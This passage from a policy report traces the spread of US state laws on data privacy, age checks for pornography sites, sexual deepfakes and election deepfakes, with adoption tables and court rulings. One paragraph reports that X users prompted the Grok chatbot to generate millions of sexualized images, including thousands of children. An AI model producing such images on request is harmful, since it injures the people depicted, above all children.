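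The lack of adoptions in 2025 is harder to interpret. Francis and Stauss (2025), in *Retrospective*, counted hundreds of privacy bills that year and many amendments to existing laws, so legislators hadn't lost interest. The lack of adoptions was probably partly luck. If each of thirty states has a 7 percent chance of adopting a law in a given year, about one year in nine will have no adoptions. Adoptions had resumed by March 2026, so a forecast in December 2025 that the wave was over would have been wrong.

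Congress has considered two national privacy bills that would have overridden most of these statutes, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 and the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024. Neither reached a floor vote. California's representatives objected to losing their state's stronger protections, much as consumer advocates had resisted a weak federal breach law.

### Age checks for pornographic websites, 2022 to 2026

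Louisiana's Act 440, which the governor signed in June 2022, lets people sue a commercial website if more than a third of its content is pornographic and it doesn't verify that visitors are adults. The site can check a digital identity card, a government-issued document or records such as mortgage or employment data. Leathern's *An Update on US Age Verification* describes the laws of Arkansas, Utah, Mississippi and Virginia as "copy-and-paste" versions of Louisiana's. Kansas later set a lower threshold, a quarter of a site's pages.

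AVPA's *State laws for adult content* (2026), a list kept by the trade association of companies that sell age checks, names 27 states. By year of enactment they fall as follows:

| Year | New states | Total | Share of remaining states that adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Louisiana | 1 | |
| 2023 | Arkansas, Mississippi, Montana, North Carolina, Texas, Utah, Virginia | 8 | 14% |
| 2024 | Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Indiana, Kansas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Tennessee | 19 | 26% |
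| 2025 | Arizona, North Dakota, Ohio, South Dakota, Wyoming | 24 | 16% |
| 2026 | Iowa, Missouri, West Virginia | 27 | 12% |

Missouri could go in either of the last two rows. Its attorney general imposed age checks by regulation in 2025, and many lists count the state from then. The legislature's own version became law on July 9, 2026 (Hayes 2026, *Kehoe signs online age verification rule into law, critics call it 'speech-chilling'*). Pornhub, one of the largest sites, had already stopped operating in the state because of the regulation (Kellogg 2026, *Age verification law for porn sites now in effect in Missouri*). The total was still 27 in late November 2026.

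Age-verification laws reached ten states in their second year and 25 in their fourth, spreading at least as fast as breach-notification laws but with a quite different partisan pattern. Of the 27 states that have passed one, 21 were fully controlled by Republicans at the time and six had divided governments. Of the 23 states that Republicans fully control in 2026, only New Hampshire has no such law.

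Individual Democrats often supported these bills. Daily Citizen's *Pornography Age Verification Laws*, from the Christian advocacy group Focus on the Family, quotes *Politico* calling them "perhaps the most bipartisan laws in the country". Five of the six states with divided governments had Democratic governors, who signed the bills or let them become law. So party control limited the spread of these laws mostly by determining which bills reached a vote. Democratic legislators in Louisiana had little reason to vote against a bill that keeps children away from pornography, but Democratic leaders in California or New York had no reason to schedule a vote on such a bill, and groups such as the ACLU opposed it as a threat to privacy and free speech.

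### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

The first states to pass age-verification laws took a legal risk, because in 2004 the Supreme Court had applied strict scrutiny to a federal law that pushed commercial websites to check ages, and left it blocked. The Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, sued over Texas's 2023 law. A federal district judge blocked the law, but an appeals court upheld its age checks under the most lenient constitutional test.

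The Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three on June 27, 2025. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, started from the settled rule that states may keep minors from sexual material that is obscene for them, even if adults have a right to see it. He reasoned that a state that may set an age limit may also require proof of age, as it does for alcohol. In his view, adults have no right to see the material without showing that they are adults, so the law burdens them only incidentally and is subject to intermediate scrutiny, which it passed. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law burdens adults' protected speech because of its content, which has always called for strict scrutiny, and that Texas should have had to show that no less restrictive method would work.

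The decision ended most of the litigation over these laws. A federal appeals court that August ordered judgment for Indiana on the free speech claim, according to Mayer Brown's *US Children's Privacy Legislation Tracker*, and the plaintiffs in Florida dropped their challenge to the state's age checks on pornography sites. The decision doesn't extend to age checks on social media or other general websites, as Bloomberg Government's *Companies Face Influx of Conflicting Age Verification Laws* points out.

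Adoption slowed after the ruling, though one might have expected it to speed up. Twenty-three states had passed the law before the ruling, and four have done so since. Ohio's governor signed one of those four as part of a budget three days after the ruling, so legislators passed only three after the decision. At the start of 2026, Daily Citizen listed ten more states where supporters hoped to pass bills that year.

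Most states that wanted the law had already adopted it by mid-2025 despite the threat of lawsuits, so the ruling changed little for them. In the other states the obstacle was political. An attempt to force a vote in Minnesota's evenly divided House failed 67 to 67, and the Illinois bill went back to committee in May 2026. The wave shifted from new states to further regulation in states that already had a law. Utah's second law, in force since May 2026, added a tax on adult sites and rules aimed at people who hide their location.

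Democratic states have been regulating children's access to the internet through measures other than pornography age checks. In September 2026 California's governor signed a bill that Liu and Alajaji (2026), in *Governor Newsom Signs Student-Backed Digital Literacy Bills Alongside Misguided Bans*, call a functional ban on social media for people under 16. A tracker of "child online safety laws" would show them spreading across party lines, although a tracker limited to pornography age checks shows a wave with few states left to spread to.

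### Three brakes, and whether a forecaster could see them coming

Federal displacement of state laws, organized industry opposition and partisan limits each affect an adoption curve differently, and a forecaster needs to recognize them early.

Counts of state laws don't show that federal preemption is coming. State spam laws were spreading faster than ever in the summer of 2003. The warning signs were that a trade association had stopped resisting legislation and begun asking for it, and that a strict state law was due to take effect on a fixed date. Industry demand for a single national rule isn't enough, because companies also asked for one on breach notification and one on consumer privacy, and Congress didn't pass either. One in three is therefore a rough starting estimate of the chance of preemption when an industry wants it. The estimate should be higher if one state is about to make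 a common business practice unlawful nationwide.

Industry opposition affects what laws say more than how many pass. No-spam registries failed in eight legislatures while labels and opt-out rules passed, and privacy laws spread in the form that Amazon helped to write. Privacy laws also spread more slowly, so opposition probably prevents some adoptions. How many it prevents depends on the industry's political support. Pornographic websites fought age checks in court and pulled out of whole states, but the laws still spread at about 18 percent a year because few legislators want to be seen defending the sites.

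A partisan limit on a law's spread is the easiest kind to detect, but also the easiest to see where none exists. At the end of 2023, eight states had age-verification laws, and Democrats had fully controlled none of them when the laws passed, although they controlled 17 of the 50 states. Eight states picked at random would include none of those 17 about one time in 40. That was good evidence that the number of states would level off in the high twenties, and a forecast based on it would have held up. The same reasoning would have failed badly on privacy. By the end of 2021, three states had privacy laws, and Democrats had fully controlled all three when the laws passed, which would also happen by chance only about one time in 40. Two years later, most states with privacy laws were Republican. Republican states joined once there was a version that businesses would accept, while no comparable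 compromise on pornography has led Democratic states to pass age-verification laws.

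## Laws on sexually explicit deepfakes, 2019 to 2026

Virginia and California passed the first state laws on sexually explicit deepfakes in 2019. By 2023 only a dozen states had one. Another 34 passed one in the next two years, and by July 2026 every state except Ohio and New Mexico had done so. The obstacles that stopped or split the spam, privacy and age-verification waves had little effect here. Both parties voted for these laws, businesses had little reason to object as long as the laws punished only individuals, and Congress passed its own law but left the states' laws in place.

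### The adoption curve

Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counts 32 states with laws on sexually explicit deepfakes in January 2025 and 45 by July 10. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* lists 46 in January 2026, and its *AI deepfake policy in Ohio* lists the same number on March 23. *Welcome to the Thursday, July 30, 2026, Brew* (Ryan, 2026), an issue of Ballotpedia's newsletter, reports 48.

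The earlier years have to come from the statutes themselves. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a list kept by a consumer advocacy group, shows which bills had passed or failed by October 2025, but not the dates. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*, from a firm that follows state legislation, gives the year of most early laws, and WashU Law's *Explicit Images* gives the dates when many laws took effect. The table combines these sources, with effective dates converted to the years the laws were signed.

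| Year | New states | Total | Share of remaining states that adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | California, Virginia | 2 | |
| 2020 | none | 2 | 0% |
| 2021 | Georgia, Hawaii, Wyoming | 5 | 6% |
| 2022 | Florida | 6 | 2% |
| 2023 | Illinois, Louisiana, Maryland, Minnesota, New York, Texas | 12 | 14% |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Idaho, Indiana, Iowa, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Mississippi, New Hampshire, North Carolina, Oklahoma, Pennsylvania, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah, Vermont, Washington, Wisconsin | 32 | 53% |
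| 2025 | Arkansas, Connecticut, Kansas, Maine, Michigan, Montana, Nebraska, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Oregon, Rhode Island, South Carolina, West Virginia | 46 | 78% |
| 2026, to July | Alaska, Missouri | 48 | 50% |

Alaska and Missouri are there by elimination. They were the only states besides Ohio and New Mexico without a law on Public Citizen's list.

The totals for the ends of 2024 and 2025 match Ballotpedia's, though the two lists could still differ on a state or two. Some of the dates are uncertain. MultiState puts Georgia's law in 2021, but WashU Law's effective date suggests 2022, and WashU Law's date for North Carolina would move that state to 2023. New York let victims sue over sexually explicit deepfakes from 2020, three years before it made sharing them a crime. MultiState's narrower list leaves out Florida, Maryland and Wyoming, so it has nine states at the end of 2023,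 and South Dakota becomes the tenth in February 2024. The 25th adoption still falls in 2024 and the 45th in 2025.

Deepfake laws spread from ten states to 45 in about two years. The same growth took four years for breach notification laws and five for intimate-image laws. Starting the count in 2020 gives a state without a deepfake law about a 19 percent chance of adopting one each year, almost the same as for breach notification. Starting in 2023, when adoptions became frequent, gives about 40 percent.

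The pattern of adoption also differs from those two waves. After ChoicePoint, the share of states without a law that passed one was highest in the first year of the rush and then declined. For sexually explicit deepfakes, that share rose three years in a row, as it should if states were copying one another. Gray's formula, which ties adoptions to the number of pairs of a state with a law and a state without, fits those years tolerably. There was one adoption for every 44 pairs in 2023, one for every 23 in 2024 and one for every 41 in 2025. But a steadily growing harm would produce the same curve without copying, and the tools for making these images also got cheaper and better every year.

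### Two subjects in one total

In its total, Ballotpedia counts each state once, whether its law covers child sexual abuse material made with AI, intimate images of adults, or both. Public Citizen marks each bill as covering everyone or minors only, which allows two rough curves. Based on WashU Law's descriptions, the last column includes six more states whose acts on child abuse material Public Citizen files under "everyone" or omits.

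| End of year | Any law | Law covering adults | Act specifically on child abuse material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2021 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 2022 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2023 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| 2024 | 32 | 27 | 20 |
| 2025 | 46 | 44 | 29 |

Laws covering adults came first and spread further. By October 2025, only Mississippi and West Virginia had laws that covered minors but not adults. The last column agrees well with a separate count by MultiState, which found that 28 states had banned the creation of AI-generated child abuse material by January 2026 (cited in Davis 2026, *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images*).

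The column still understates how many states protect children, because laws that cover all ages also protect them. It also omits older laws, since Ballotpedia leaves out those passed before 2019 to avoid making the wave look decades old. Congress banned computer-generated child pornography in 1996, and some states passed similar language in the 1990s. Some legislatures probably passed nothing on child abuse material after 2019 because their prosecutors already had the laws they needed.

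Ballotpedia also reports how many states cover both subjects: 33 in July 2025, 18 in January and March 2026, and 36 in July 2026. Repeals do not explain the drop to 18, and neither does Ballotpedia. The 33 and the 36 come from its yearly reviews, while the 18 comes from standing web pages. Going by the dates of the statutes, about fifteen states covered both subjects at the end of 2024. The 18 most likely dates from around then, and editors updated the total beside it without changing the breakdown. Ballotpedia may instead have used a stricter definition for the 18, since Public Citizen's list shows 21 states with a general law and a separate one for minors. Either way, the number of states covering both subjects actually rose from 33 to 36 between July 2025 and July 2026.

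The two kinds of law also face different constitutional limits. In 2002 the Supreme Court struck down the part of the 1996 federal act that banned images merely appearing to show a minor, because making them had harmed no real child. But courts have consistently treated pictures altered to show an identifiable child as child pornography, according to North Dakota Legislative Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Sexual Exploitation* (2026). Arizona's 2025 law covers only actual minors. That same year Texas banned explicit images of minors whether or not the child exists, which WashU Law thinks may invite a First Amendment challenge.

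Early rulings on sexually explicit images of fictional children come from federal prosecutions. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences*, from the National Association of Attorneys General, describes a Wisconsin man charged with using an image generator to make thousands of them. The judge dismissed the possession charge because the Constitution protects private possession of obscene material at home, but kept the production and distribution charges. In January 2026 another court refused to extend that protection to pictures on a phone the defendant was carrying in a diner.

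### A phrase added to an old statute

States could often cover deepfakes by changing little more than a definition in an existing law. By the end of 2019, 46 states had intimate-image laws, and child pornography had been illegal everywhere for decades. In 2019, Virginia added fabricated images to its revenge porn law. Alabama widened its definition of child sexual abuse material to include "virtually indistinguishable depictions" made by computer, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. North Dakota's House Bill 1386 (2025) defined "computer-generated image" and expanded the definition of a minor to include a computer-generated representation of one, so the chapter's existing offenses covered AI images without separate new crimes.

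WashU Law's table has 49 entries from 32 states, and the titles of 33 of them describe an amendment or revision. If the same two-thirds holds for all 48 states with deepfake laws, about 32 amended an old statute and about 16 wrote a new one, as Louisiana did. This estimate is rough because some titles are misleading. Alabama's entry isn't labeled an amendment, although the state widened an older law. The entries for Massachusetts and Wyoming are labeled amendments, although neither state had an intimate-image law to amend. They were among the last states to pass one, and they included computer-made images from the start. South Carolina did the same in its 2025 act, which completed the intimate-image wave and was also part of the deepfake wave.

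Amending an existing law to cover deepfakes is quick because the legislature has already debated the main issues. The penalty, the exceptions and the mental state that prosecutors must prove are already in the statute, and courts in several states have upheld them. The bill is a page or two long, goes to a criminal law committee that knows the subject, and requires no new agency or budget. Makse and Volden's finding that a policy's fit with past practice affects its chances of adoption seems to apply here.

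Deepfake bills seem to have been much easier to pass than other AI bills in 2025. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) counted 1,080 AI bills, of which 301 dealt with deepfakes. Governors signed 68 of the 301, or 23 percent. Fewer than 11 percent of all the AI bills became law, so the rate for the rest can't have been much above 6 percent. MultiState calls deepfakes an easy target for lawmakers, particularly where the images are sexual. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo's *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (2025) found 319 state deepfake bills from 2019 to 2024 combined.

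An amended law, however, keeps the faults of the old one. Foley found that most intimate-image statutes required some intent to harm. If a state adds "or a digitally altered image" to one of these, a person who makes deepfakes of a classmate for fun, or sells them, can argue that he meant no harm. The first part of North Dakota's offense of distributing sexual images has this requirement, but the state also punishes anyone who keeps sharing an image after the person shown has objected.

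### What set off the rush

In the autumn of 2023, girls at several high schools learned that classmates had used AI to make nude pictures of them. MultiState's *States Address the Alarming Proliferation of Nonconsensual Sexual Deepfakes* describes parents, school officials and lawmakers calling for legislation when nine states had such laws. In late January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift reached an audience of tens of millions on the social network X.

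The Swift images probably helped bills that were already in committee, in the months when nearly every legislature was sitting. Twenty states acted in 2024, but the timing supports only part of the common view that the images led to these laws. Six states had already acted in 2023, before the school cases had had time to produce a statute. South Dakota's 2024 law was in force by February 12, less than three weeks after the Swift images appeared, so the bill must have been well advanced by then. The images also can't explain 2025, when 14 of the 18 remaining states acted without any comparable scandal.

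Legislative calendars account for some of that. Montana, Nevada and North Dakota had no regular session in 2024, and all three acted in 2025. Texas, the fourth state on that schedule, had acted in 2023. Steadily rising pressure seems to account for the rest. Tech companies and the public report suspected child abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. According to NAAG, about 4,700 of those reports involved generative AI in 2023. North Dakota Legislative Council gives 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. NAAG gives 400,000 for 2025, about 182,000 of them actionable, so the two must be counting different things, but both show a steep rise. Legislators in 2025 were also more likely to have heard from a local family. Repeated scandals in new towns may prompt more legislatures to act than one famous case would.

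The largest incident came when only four states still had no law. Over eleven days in December 2025 and January 2026, users of X prompted Grok, the chatbot built into the site, to make an estimated three million sexualized images, about 23,000 of them of children. Thirty-five attorneys general wrote to its developer, xAI, demanding safeguards. New Mexico's bill died in February, during the uproar, but Alaska and Missouri passed laws that spring or summer.

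### Both parties, and two holdouts

Ballotpedia's figures on party cover all deepfake laws, including those on elections, but 42 of the 64 deepfake laws that states enacted in the first half of 2025 were about sexual images.

| | 2019 to July 2025 | January to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 174 | 64 |
| In states under full Republican control | 80 | 37 |
| In states under full Democratic control | 69 | 15 |
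| In states with divided government | 25 | 12 |
| Sponsors from both parties | 83 | 30 |
| Democratic sponsors only | 47 | 15 |
| Republican sponsors only | 34 | 14 |

Through the end of 2024, Democratic states had 54 laws and Republican states had 43 (the first column minus the second). Republican states then pulled ahead in 2025. Part of the swing comes from the July cutoff, because California's governor signs most bills in September and October. Of the first twelve states to adopt laws on sexual deepfakes, Democrats fully controlled six, Republicans fully controlled four, and two had divided governments.

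In 2025, 28 percent of the bills with sponsors from both parties had become law by July, compared with 16 percent of those with only Republican sponsors and 11 percent of those with only Democratic sponsors. Bipartisan sponsorship may not explain the difference, since legislators like to sponsor bills that are going to pass anyway.

The two states without a law are Ohio, under full Republican control, and New Mexico, under full Democratic control. Nobody in Ohio publicly opposes a ban on AI-generated child abuse material. But Evans (2026) explains in *The question of who has standing to sue is holding up Ohio* that Senate Bill 163, which contains the ban, also requires watermarks on AI content, extends identity fraud to fake voices and images, and lets anyone harmed by misuse sue. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce objected to the right to sue, the same provision that defeated privacy bills in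 Washington State. Bill Blessing, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, answered that an attorney general who takes donations from technology companies can decline to enforce the law.

*Senate Bill 163* (Ohio House, 2025) passed the Ohio Senate on May 20, 2026, and went to a House committee a week later. It still had not passed in November, when Trau (2026) reported on lawmakers' December deadline in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*. Two-thirds of the other states found it easier to pass an amendment limited to one subject.

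New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 22* (2026) would have amended the state's 2015 intimate-image law to cover "sensitive deepfake images." In even years, the legislature meets for only 30 days, mostly on the budget, and the governor decides what else it may consider. KSFR's *As worldwide crackdown on Grok chatbot continues, New Mexico AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that Governor Michelle Lujan Grisham did not put the bill on the agenda, so no committee heard it. The sponsor, Christine Chandler, plans to try again in the 60-day session of 2027, though two bills failed in the last 60-day session, in 2025.

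### From people who share to companies that build

The early laws mostly punished the person who shared an image, as intimate-image laws do. Later laws extended to the person who made it, even if nobody else saw it. Texas's Senate Bill 441 (2025), for example, makes it a crime to create an intimate deepfake without consent. Section 230, the federal liability shield for websites, made it harder for states to hold them liable, but Congress can pass laws that override it.

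Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The Act creates seven federal crimes, which cover publishing real intimate images or "digital forgeries" and threatening to publish either. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to cause harm or that the publication did cause it. If the victim is a minor, they have less to prove and the maximum penalties are higher. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty.

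CAN-SPAM preempted most state spam law, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not preempt state laws on AI-made intimate images. The Act also came too late to have started the wave of state laws, because at least 32 states already had them and most of the 2025 legislative sessions were nearly over. It protects only real, identifiable people, so wholly invented images of children fall under older obscenity law. It also does not let victims sue. Congress gave victims of real intimate images that right in 2022, and the DEFIANCE bill would let victims of deepfakes sue whoever made or shared them. By February 2026, the Senate had passed the bill and it was waiting for a vote in the House.

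Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, studied how far the law reaches beyond individuals. They sorted the technology behind these images into eleven categories, from training data and image generators through websites, search engines and app stores to hosting companies and payment processors. They then marked which categories each of 63 state laws from 44 states targets. Only five laws, or 8 percent, explicitly dealt with technology companies or tools.

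That figure is slightly too low because the researchers used only the laws that Public Citizen's list marks as covering everyone. This filter would have excluded California's Assembly Bill 621 and Florida's House Bill 1161, which the list labels "platform requirements". The figure is also slightly generous because one of the five laws counted is Texas's, in which developers of publicly available AI software appear in an exemption. Even with both platform laws added, the share is only about 11 percent.

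The table sets out the five laws, together with the federal Act and a newer one from Minnesota that the researchers discuss separately.

| Law | Whom it reaches | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 981 (2024) | Social media platforms | Must give users an accessible way to report images |
| New York A 8808 (2024) | Websites | Victims can get a court order for permanent removal |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) | Platforms with users' content | Must remove reported images within 48 hours |
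| Tennessee H 769 (2025) | People who make, distribute or possess tools designed to create the banned material | Makes it a crime |
| Arkansas HB 1529 (2025) | Developers of image generators that someone used to make deepfakes | Attorney general can sue if they lacked reasonable safeguards |
| Texas SB 441 (2025) | People who create intimate deepfakes | Makes it a crime, with an exemption for developers of public AI software |
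| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | Owners of websites, apps and other services | Must not undress people in images, or let users do so |

Which companies a law covers depends on its wording. Tennessee's law applies to tools based on their purpose, while Arkansas's depends on what someone has done with them. As Ding and colleagues point out, an app built to undress people that nobody has used yet could break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. A general-purpose chatbot that millions of people misuse could break Arkansas's law but not Tennessee's. Minnesota's law, enacted on May 7, 2026, avoids the problem by prohibiting the act of undressing someone in an image, whatever else the service does. It seems to cover both single-purpose undressing apps and chatbots like Grok, but it leaves out the company that trained the underlying model. The European Union has since banned such apps as well.

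Undressing apps are a real business that state laws can only partly control. Ding and colleagues cite a 2026 count of 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads in total. Both companies removed dozens after press coverage, though no state law required it. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sexually explicit deepfakes, closed in May 2025 because a service provider cut it off. But when Civitai, a site that hosts AI models, banned models of real people, users copied more than 5,000 of those models to another host. And when someone runs a model on a home computer, there is no platform that could report the images and no app owner for Minnesota to penalize.

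Victims have also sued without waiting for laws on deepfake tools. In late 2025 a 16-year-old sued the developer of ClothOff, an undressing app, in federal court in New Jersey. She alleges that classmates used the app on Instagram photos taken when she was 14.

MultiState expected bills in 2026 to cover more than individual creators, and Minnesota's is the clearest example so far. If bans on undressing tools are a separate kind of law, they have barely begun to spread, and states can't adopt them just by amending an old criminal statute. A legislature has to decide which companies are responsible, and those companies have lobbyists, unlike the people who share the images.

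## Election deepfake laws, 2019 to 2026

Texas passed the first election deepfake law in June 2019, and California passed one that October. No other state passed one for more than three years. States also began passing laws on sexually explicit deepfakes in 2019, and by July 2026, 48 states had them, but only 33 had election deepfake laws. Legislators of both parties voted for both kinds. But election deepfake laws restrict speech about candidates, which the First Amendment protects more strongly than almost any other speech, and opponents have challenged the laws of California, Hawaii and Minnesota in federal court.

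### The adoption curve

Public Citizen keeps a separate tracker for election bills that lists the month each one passed or failed. It shows enacted bills in 33 states, the same total as in *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026).

| Year | New states | Total | Share of remaining states that adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | California, Texas | 2 | |
| 2020–22 | none | 2 | 0% |
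| 2023 | Michigan, Minnesota, Washington | 5 | 6% |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | 21 | 36% |
| 2025 | Kentucky, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota | 28 | 24% |
| 2026, to July | Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee, Vermont | 33 | 23% |

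The totals of 21 and 28 also match Ballotpedia's for January and July 2025. The tenth state adopted an election deepfake law in March 2024, and the 25th, Montana, did so in May 2025. From 2020 on, a state without an election deepfake law had about an 11 percent chance of adopting one each year, compared with 19 percent for a law on sexually explicit deepfakes. The gap was widest in 2025, when 78 percent of the states without a law on sexual deepfakes passed one, compared with 24 percent of the states without one on election deepfakes.

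In eight of the twelve states that acted in 2025 and 2026, earlier bills had failed or, in Louisiana, been vetoed. Montana had no regular session in 2024 and used the time to look at other states' laws. A May 2024 memo by the Montana Legislature's staff lists each law's requirements and penalties. Most of those laws were only weeks or months old, so the memo could not show how well they worked.

Party control made little difference to adoption. Democrats fully controlled 14 of the 33 states when they adopted, Republicans controlled 13, and six had divided governments. Of the 17 states without a law, ten are Republican, four are Democratic, and three are divided. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) found that only one Democrat had voted against any of that year's bills. This partisan tilt is mild compared with that of the age-verification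 laws, which no Democratic state adopted.

Few of the 17 states rejected election deepfake laws outright. In 11, a bill has passed at least one chamber since 2024. Virginia's bills passed both chambers, but the governor vetoed them in March 2025. Alaska's legislators removed the deepfake provision from a general elections bill that passed both chambers.

### The robocall and the election calendar

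In January 2024, many registered Democrats in New Hampshire got a phone call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Larkin's *Regulating Election Deepfakes* (2025), prosecutors charged the man responsible, who had no formal tie to any campaign, with 26 counts. New Hampshire had no deepfake statute yet, so they relied on existing law. A jury acquitted him in 2025. The state passed two laws on election deepfakes that summer.

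Sixteen states adopted election deepfake laws in 2024, but the January robocall that imitated President Biden's voice may explain only part of this. California's legislature cited the call when it passed new laws that September. However, three states had already adopted laws in 2023, and MultiState's *Deepfakes in Electoral Campaigns* counted bills in seven others that year. Wisconsin's bill also dates from 2023, and six states finished theirs by the end of March 2024, which would be quick for bills prompted by a call in late January. Deepfake images of Taylor Swift also appeared that January, and it is unclear how much each scandal contributed.

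The election calendar alone explains little. Neither the 2020 presidential election nor the 2022 midterms prompted any state to pass its first law. Fourteen of the sixteen states that adopted laws in 2024 did so by August, in time for the November vote, which is consistent with an election effect. But 2025 had no federal general election, and its yearly adoption rate was no lower than that of the first half of 2026, a midterm year. Three of the seven 2025 adopters (Montana, Nevada and North Dakota) had no regular session in 2024. Without them, the 2025 rate falls to about 15 percent, which leaves room for a modest election-year effect. It is plausible that cheap voice and image generators created demand for the laws after 2022, and that the approaching presidential election gave legislators a deadline.

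### Why the counts ran from 29 to 33

Counts of states with election deepfake laws ranged from 29 to 31 in the summer of 2026. Public Citizen's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* called Maryland the 30th state in May. NCSL counted 31 in June, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), an article by a policy scholar at the University of Denver. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also gives 31. Curi and Deehan's *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* (2026) used NCSL's data but reported 29 because it left out laws that courts had struck down.

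| Total | Who counted | Missing from the list of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | Ballotpedia, July | None |
| 31 | NCSL, June | Massachusetts and probably Pennsylvania |
| 30 | Public Citizen, May | Apparently Massachusetts and Hawaii, plus Louisiana, which acted in June |
| 29 | NCSL's laws in effect, June | Massachusetts, California, Hawaii and probably Pennsylvania |

Ballotpedia counts every state that has ever enacted an election deepfake law. Its count therefore includes Massachusetts, whose law expired in February 2025, and Hawaii, whose law a federal judge blocked in January 2026. Ballotpedia's newsletter notes that these two laws are no longer in effect.

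Pennsylvania is hard to classify. *Deepfakes in Elections* (Kuckuk, 2025), a briefing by an NCSL analyst, listed 25 states in June 2025, not including Massachusetts. Adding Rhode Island, which acted in July, and the five states that followed in 2026 gives 31 and leaves only Pennsylvania uncounted. An analyst could reasonably say that Pennsylvania has no election deepfake law, because its 2025 act makes digital forgery a crime in general and its House passed a separate bill on elections.

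California belongs less clearly among the states whose laws were struck down. It passed three election deepfake laws in September 2024, and the lawsuits concern two of them. The third, AB 2355, requires political committees to label ads made with AI, so a list of states with some law in force should include California. Removing only Massachusetts and Hawaii from the 33 leaves 31 states. That matches NCSL's June total, but this list includes Pennsylvania instead of Hawaii.

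### Labels, bans and time windows

Most election deepfake laws require a label. A campaign can still run an ad in which its opponent says something he never said, as long as the ad discloses that it was made or altered with AI. A few states ban such ads even with a label. Of the first 20 states to pass election deepfake laws, the R Street Institute counted 17 that require labels and three that ban the ads (California, Minnesota and Texas). NCSL's 2026 count is 28 label laws and three bans (Maryland, Minnesota and Texas).

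Ballotpedia's newsletter and MultiState each count four bans, but Ballotpedia includes California and MultiState includes Oregon. The Montana memo and NCSL both describe Oregon's law as a labeling requirement, so it probably shouldn't count as a ban.

| State | Form | When it applies | Other terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas (2019) | Ban | 30 days before an election | Covers only video |
| Minnesota (2023) | Ban | 90 days before an election; since 2024, also 90 days before a party's nominating convention and once absentee voting starts | A state or local candidate who breaks it forfeits the nomination or office |
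| Colorado (2024) | Label | 60 days before a primary, 90 before a general election | The file's metadata must name the AI tool and the time of creation |
| Hawaii (2024, blocked 2026) | Label | February to the general election in even years | Up to a felony if the offender intended violence |
| Maryland (2026) | Ban | All year | Up to five years in prison and a $5,000 fine |

In July 2025, 18 of the 28 states with election deepfake laws applied them only for a set number of days around an election, most often the 90 days before it. This limits the burden on speech to the period when a false video can do the most damage and there is least time to correct it, but it leaves the rest of the year uncovered.

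Who can enforce these laws also varies by state. According to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), the candidate shown in the deepfake can sue in most states, only the state can act in Maryland, and anyone can sue in California. Some laws have large gaps. Louisiana's 2026 labeling law carries up to two years in prison but does not cover deepfakes of candidates for federal office.

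States chose to require labels before researchers knew whether they work. Kuckuk (2025) told Vermont legislators in April that research on labels was unclear, that the effects were small and that a label might hurt the campaign that used it. In a later pair of experiments with 7,579 Americans, described in the Kansas Press Association article, people who saw warning labels on misleading AI images were less likely to believe the posts' claims. But a label that only identified an image as AI-made, the kind most of the state laws require, did little to change their willingness to share it.

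### California's two laws in court

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", posted a fake campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls labeled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without that label, and Governor Gavin Newsom replied that such manipulation should be illegal. On September 17, Newsom signed AB 2839, aimed at people who distribute deceptive election media, and AB 2655, aimed at platforms. Kohls sued minutes later, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

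AB 2839 covered media that would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person and was likely to harm a candidate's prospects, from 120 days before an election and, in some cases, until 60 days after. Anyone who received such media could sue for damages. Satire was exempt only if it carried a label. On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law while the case continued, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The satire site The Babylon Bee and others then joined the suit, and Mendez ruled for them and Kohls in August 2025. The opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), proceeds in stages:

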